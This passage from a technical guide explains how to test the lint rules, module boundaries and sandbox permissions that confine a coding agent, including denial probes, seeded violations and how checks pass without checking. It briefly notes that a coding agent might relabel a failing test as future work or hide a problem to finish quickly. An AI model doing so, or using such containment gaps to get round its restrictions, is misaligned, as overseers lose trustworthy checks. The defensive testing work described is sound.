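  assert.equal(result.fatalErrorCount, 0);
  return result.messages.filter((m) =>
    m.ruleId === "no-restricted-imports" && m.severity === 2).length;
}

test("flags a renamed import", async () => {
  const code = 'import { exec as run } from "node:child_process";';
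  assert.equal(await violations(code, "src/log-trimmer.ts"), 1);
});

test("ignores an import of runSuite", async () => {
  const code = 'import { runSuite } from "./process-runner.ts";';
  assert.equal(await violations(code, "src/main.ts"), 0);
});

test("known gap: misses execa", async () => {
  const code = 'import { execa } from "execa";';
  assert.equal(await violations(code, "src/log-trimmer.ts"), 0);
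});
```

ESLint finds no forbidden imports in code it can't parse, so without the `fatalErrorCount` line, a typo in the second or third test could make that test pass by breaking the syntax.

The third test records a known gap, as OpenClaw's `window.open` test does, but states the gap in its title. If somebody adds `execa` to the list, the test will fail and they can change the expected result to 1.

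In a Semgrep test file, the comment `ruleid` marks code that the rule must flag, `ok` marks code that it must ignore, and `todoruleid` marks code that it should flag but doesn't yet. Semgrep's example of such a gap is `eval` stored in a variable. Semgrep's test command never fails on a `todoruleid` line, so it doesn't alert anyone when a change to the rule closes the gap.

The security firm Trail of Bits forbids `todoruleid` in its instructions for writing Semgrep rules and requires every test to pass. This stops an author from relabelling a failing test as future work, which a coding agent might well do, but it also leaves no record of what the rule misses. A reasonable compromise is to allow a known-gap test only if it references another test showing that a different layer stops the same code. For `execa`, that would be the test that the planning process can't start programs.

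The team can't rely on documentation to list the gaps. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 246 security analysers and reports that more than half of the papers about them don't systematically describe the tool's limitations.

If the team writes its own rules, it can use the test tool from typescript-eslint, which requires each forbidden example to list the errors it should produce, so an unrelated error can't make the test pass. Sarj goes further and runs the examples in a rule's documentation as unit tests. But its rule on run-time loading accepts an example that imports the restricted library `axios` in the ordinary way, because a different rule covers ordinary imports. Both rules could pass their own tests in a repository that had turned one of them off. The tests above avoid this problem by loading the repository's real configuration.

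One example of each kind isn't enough, because small changes to the surrounding code can affect a match. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested regex rules that look for leaked passwords and keys. In Mishra's own scanner, the rules found at least 99.76% of the generated keys in each of ten contexts, but only 52.33% when the key ended in a hyphen. Rerunning the same tests showed that the first attempted fix, though plausible, had completely broken two rules on a case they had previously handled.

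*StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write small programs that break a rule, then to rewrite them without changing what they do, for instance by renaming a variable or adding a branch that never runs. A sound rule should give the same result for both versions. The method found 64 apparently faulty rules in five widely used analysers. When the paper appeared, the analysers' developers had fixed two and confirmed three more, and the other 59 lacked outside confirmation.

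### Testing the module boundary

For the owner module's package, the test attempts a forbidden import and an allowed one from a different package:

```js
test("blocks the internal file", async () => {
  await assert.rejects(
    import("process-runner/internal/start.js"),
    { code: "ERR_PACKAGE_PATH_NOT_EXPORTED" },
  );
});

test("offers runSuite", async () => {
  const { runSuite } = await import("process-runner");
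  assert.equal(typeof runSuite, "function");
});
```

The first test has to check the error code, because a test that accepted any error would also pass if somebody misspelled the package name or forgot to install the package. The second test catches a related mistake, an export map that blocks everything.

Node.js gives the same error for an unlisted path whether or not the file exists, so if a developer renames `internal` to `private` and accidentally exports the new folder, the first test still passes. The test should therefore take its paths from the files actually in the package. It should also run in plain Node.js, since some test frameworks resolve modules themselves and may not apply the export map.

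In Go or Bazel, the equivalent test is a small build that must fail with a visibility error. For an SES compartment, the test runs a module that imports `node:child_process` and checks for the message from the team's import hook. A second version should compute the module name at run time.

### Denial probes

A denial probe attempts a forbidden operation in the real configuration and passes only if something refuses it. To probe the planning process, the launcher starts `probe.js` instead of `main.js` and leaves everything else unchanged:

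```js
function expectDenied(name, attempt) {
  try {
    attempt();
  } catch (error) {
    if (error.code === "ERR_ACCESS_DENIED") return;
    throw new Error(`${name}: failed for another reason`, { cause: error });
  }
  throw new Error(`${name}: allowed`);
}

expectDenied("Start a program", () =>
  spawnSync(process.execPath, ["--version"]));
expectDenied("Read another file", () => readFileSync("/etc/hostname"));

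readFileSync("/srv/agent/planner/main.js");
console.log("All probes finished");
```

The program in the first probe is Node.js itself, which certainly exists, so a missing program can't be mistaken for a refusal. The last read is permitted, so it has to succeed. If `main.js` begins by dropping permissions, `probe.js` has to begin by dropping the same ones.

The test passes only if the process exits normally and prints the final line. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, shows why an exit code alone is poor evidence. Hill tested his program for checking packages of research evidence on 16 packages that it should reject. Hill's test reported that the program had refused all 16, but the program had never started. Each run had ended with exit code 127 ("command not found"), and the test counted any nonzero code as a refusal.

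Every process needs its own probes:

| Process | Attempts that must fail | Operation that must work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Start a program, open a connection, read a file outside its folder | Request the unit tests and receive the result |
| Test-running | Connect to the host, read a planted file in the developer's home directory | Run one passing test and one failing test, and report each correctly |
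| Fetching | Start a program, fetch an internal address, follow a redirect to one | Fetch a known documentation page |

Network probes are easy to get wrong because a request can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. The team should start a small server on the host, connect to it from outside the sandbox to confirm that it answers, and then try again from inside. The server's log shows whether the second connection arrived. The probe should use the host's network address, because inside bubblewrap `localhost` refers to the sandbox.

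A probe can also follow a symbolic link from the project copy to a planted file outside it. Anthropic warns that a program must resolve such links before it checks a path. All planted files should contain fake secrets, in case a probe succeeds.

Permitted destinations need probes too, as the Cowork attack showed. Anthropic now recommends treating an allowed domain as a grant of every function available there. One probe of the fetching process could send an `ask_model` message with an extra field containing a different API key. The provider's test account should show that the request used the agent's own key.

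### Checks that pass without checking

The tests themselves can stop working, and a test that checks nothing usually passes.

**A scan can report success without scanning any files.** In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran Semgrep on 20,000 C and C++ samples. Every run reported success, including 113 that scanned no files. In their main set of 19,744 samples, 78.96% of the runs had warnings about parsing problems or rule timeouts. TypeScript should produce fewer warnings because C and C++ are unusually hard to parse, but a reported success still doesn't show that the code was fully scanned. The merge check should use the scanner's list of files and errors as well as its exit code.

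**A path filter skips a new directory.** Suppose a developer adds `plugins/`, and the lint configuration covers only `src/`. The team can reuse the `violations` function to pretend that every source file contains a forbidden import:

```js
// files: every tracked source file, from git ls-files
assert.ok(files.length > 0);
for (const file of files) {
  const expected = file === "src/process-runner.ts" ? 0 : 1;
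  const found = await violations('import "node:child_process";', file);
  assert.equal(found, expected, file);
}
```

This test finds new directories, unexpected file extensions, and configuration entries that turn the rule off or shorten its list. The first line stops the test from passing on an empty list. On its first run, the test will probably fail on build scripts and configuration files, and the team has to decide which of them the rule should cover.

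**One launch script may lack a permission flag.** An agent typically has several start commands, such as a production service, a container, an `npm` script and a debugging shortcut. The team should list them all and run the probes through each one, or make them all call the same launcher. Searching the scripts for `--permission` isn't enough, because on Node.js 24 a script can contain that flag and still allow connections. The probes should also run again after every Node.js upgrade, because the flag's effect can differ between versions.

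**A dependency update brings in a primitive.** A formatting library might start calling `git` in a minor release. When the lockfile changes, the merge check can search the old and new versions of each changed package for the primitives in the inventory and flag any new match for review. To test this, the team can install a harmless package from a local folder, then install a second version that imports `child_process`. The check should stop the second version.

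**The test is there but doesn't run.** Some of Hill's tests depended on files from other repositories. A path error made six of them skip themselves in the automatic build that was meant to run them, and the build still passed. A required test that skips itself should therefore count as a failure.

Hill also measured how many of his program's refusals the tests covered by deleting each refusal in turn and running all the tests. For 75 of the 112 refusals, every test still passed. Fixing the four flaws he had found by hand raised the number of covered refusals from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, while writing a test for each uncovered refusal raised it to 112 of 119. The second increase is partly inevitable, since Hill designed each new test to fail when its refusal was deleted, and all the figures come from his own program.

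Deleting each refusal in an owner module and running the tests is still a good exercise. For example, a developer might delete the line in `http-client.ts` that refuses unlisted addresses. If the only test uses a made-up host name and expects an error, it still passes, because the request fails anyway. The test needs an unlisted address that would respond. However, this exercise can't reveal a refusal that nobody wrote. Even after Hill's tests covered every refusal he had counted, the program accepted a package containing a link to a file outside the package.

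### Seeding violations

The tests so far cover one layer at a time. In mutation testing, developers make small changes to a program and check whether its tests fail. Seeded-violation testing applies the same idea to restrictions. The team inserts known violations and records which layer stops each one.

1. Write violations for each of the seven path types, and place them in ordinary modules, tools, scripts and a new directory.
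2. Give each violation a harmless, visible effect, such as starting a program that prints a unique word.
3. Run it with all restrictions off to confirm that it works.
4. Run each layer separately, then all of them together, and record the results for every violation.
5. Remove the violation and confirm that the alarm stops.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but a violation that never runs makes the runtime look effective. Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, inserted data leaks into Android apps. Their most productive method placed 7,867 leaks, and they could confirm that 1,708 of them (about 22%) ran.

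In step 4, the static rule passes only if it reports the inserted line for the right reason. Tang and colleagues examined cases where a tool's score had dropped sharply between years, and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 findings from another analyser, Infer, touched a line that the security fix had changed. Many of the apparent successes were unrelated warnings in the right file. Step 5 helps detect this, because an unrelated warning remains after the violation is gone. Loembe's *SATE VI Preliminary Results* describes a similar measure used by the US standards agency NIST, which calculates the share of detected bugs that a tool stops reporting once they are fixed.

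Studies of this kind have found large gaps in respected tools. FlowDroid, a widely used data-flow analyser for Android, missed 987 of the 2,026 leaks that Ami and colleagues gave it. They traced the misses to 13 undocumented flaws, including failures to recognise several callbacks. *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* (2020) reports a similar experiment with six analysers for blockchain programs, which also missed bugs of kinds they were supposed to detect.

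In *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021) seeded 20,303 misuses of encryption functions and tested nine detectors. They found 19 flaws, many in more than one detector, for a total of 76 detector failures. In 45 of the 76, the detector caught the plain form of the misuse but missed a variation. For example, one detector flagged the outdated cipher `"DES"` but not `"des"`, although Java treats the two names alike. The equivalent pair for the example agent is `node:child_process` and `child_process`.

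The study also distinguishes between developers who make an honest mistake, those who respond to a warning with a bad fix, and those who hide the problem to finish quickly. A coding agent can behave like any of the three, so in a repository where agents work, some seeds should be code an agent might write after reading the lint message, such as a new helper in an exempt folder.

The team should keep the seeds and run them regularly. The Android study found that flaws a tool's developers had fixed could return in later versions. NIST (2023) advises testing analysers on one's own code before using them in production, since published results come from other people's programs.

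### Counting the layers together

In a hypothetical test, the team seeds 30 violations. The lint rule flags 15 of them, missing half, and the runtime restrictions block 27, missing a tenth.

If the two kinds of miss were independent, we could multiply the rates. Half of a tenth is 5%, and 5% of 30 is 1.5, so we would expect one or two violations to get past both layers. But the results for each violation show something else:

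| | Runtime blocks it | Runtime misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags it | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Rule misses it | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 27 | 3 | 30 |

Three violations, twice the expected number, get past both layers. All three are in `scripts/release.ts`. The lint configuration covers only `src/`, and developers start the script directly with `node`, without the launcher's flags. Both layers miss the script because nobody thought of it as part of the agent.

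With 15 misses for the rule and three for the runtime, anywhere from zero to three violations could have gotten past both. To find the exact number, the team has to record which layers stopped each violation and count the ones that none stopped.

The table also shows that the runtime blocks everything the rule flags, so the rule adds no protection in this set. The rule is still useful for its early error messages, but this evidence doesn't support describing it as a second barrier.

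Real tools often miss the same problems. Ami and colleagues checked seven Android analysers for the 25 flaws they had found, and each flaw appeared in at least two of them, even among tools that shared no code. Adding a second linter may therefore help less than its own detection rate suggests. NIST's evaluation counted how many tools found each bug, and a team can do the same to see what each new layer adds.

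### What a clean result shows

Suppose the team brings the release script under both layers, tests again, and all 30 violations fail. This shows the restrictions stop those 30. The team could generalize this result to future violations only if the 30 were a random sample of them.

Even then, catching all 30 violations would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. If a fraction *p* of all violations gets through, the chance that 30 random ones are all caught is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The rule of three, a quick approximation, puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* random trials without a miss. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 such trials.

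The trials also have to be independent. A lint rule produces the same result for the same kind of code, so testing it on ten renamed imports in ten files adds little to testing it on one. For this reason, Mishra counted 400 generated keys of ten types as ten observations. If the 30 violations are variations on seven path types, the formula with *n* = 7 gives a limit of about 35%.

Seeded violations aren't a random sample, because people tend to write the violations they already know about, and those are the ones their rules cover. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) raises a similar concern about bugs that a program called LAVA inserts automatically. Testing tools commonly find these bugs while natural ones remain hidden, so the paper suggests that the inserted bugs may be easier to find.

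The team can make its sample more realistic by asking someone who hasn't seen the rules to write some of the violations. It can also give a coding agent ordinary tasks that could easily lead to a violation, such as adding the commit hash to a log line, and record what it tries. Neither method produces a random sample, so it is better to report "we stopped these 30 cases" than a percentage.

### A checklist for the reviewer

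A reviewer deciding whether the work is done should ask for evidence for each item. A failure in any of items 1 to 8 is a reason to send the work back. Item 9 may involve risks that the team can reasonably accept, and item 10 tests the evidence itself.

1. **Inventory.** Every path to a primitive has an owner and a reason, and no entry still says "unknown".
2. **Rule tests.** They cover code to flag, code to ignore and known gaps. Each known gap names a test at another layer that stops the same code.
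3. **Scope.** The lint rule applies to every tracked source file except the exemptions on a reviewed list, and the scope test fails on an empty list.
4. **Module boundary.** A forbidden import fails with the expected error, and the permitted import works.
5. **Denial probes.** They pass through every start command, with the production settings and the production version of Node.js.
6. **Reasons.** Each probe checks why the operation failed and has a matching operation that succeeds.
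7. **Completeness.** The build log shows how many required tests ran, and none of them skipped itself.
8. **Dependencies.** A test package that adds a primitive triggers a review.
9. **Seeded violations.** There is a result for each violation at each layer. For any violation that no layer stopped, a named person has either arranged a fix or accepted the risk until a stated date.
10. **A deliberate break.** On a test branch, the reviewer removes one permission flag, one entry from the import restriction and one refusal from an owner module, one at a time. The build fails each time, and its message identifies what is missing.
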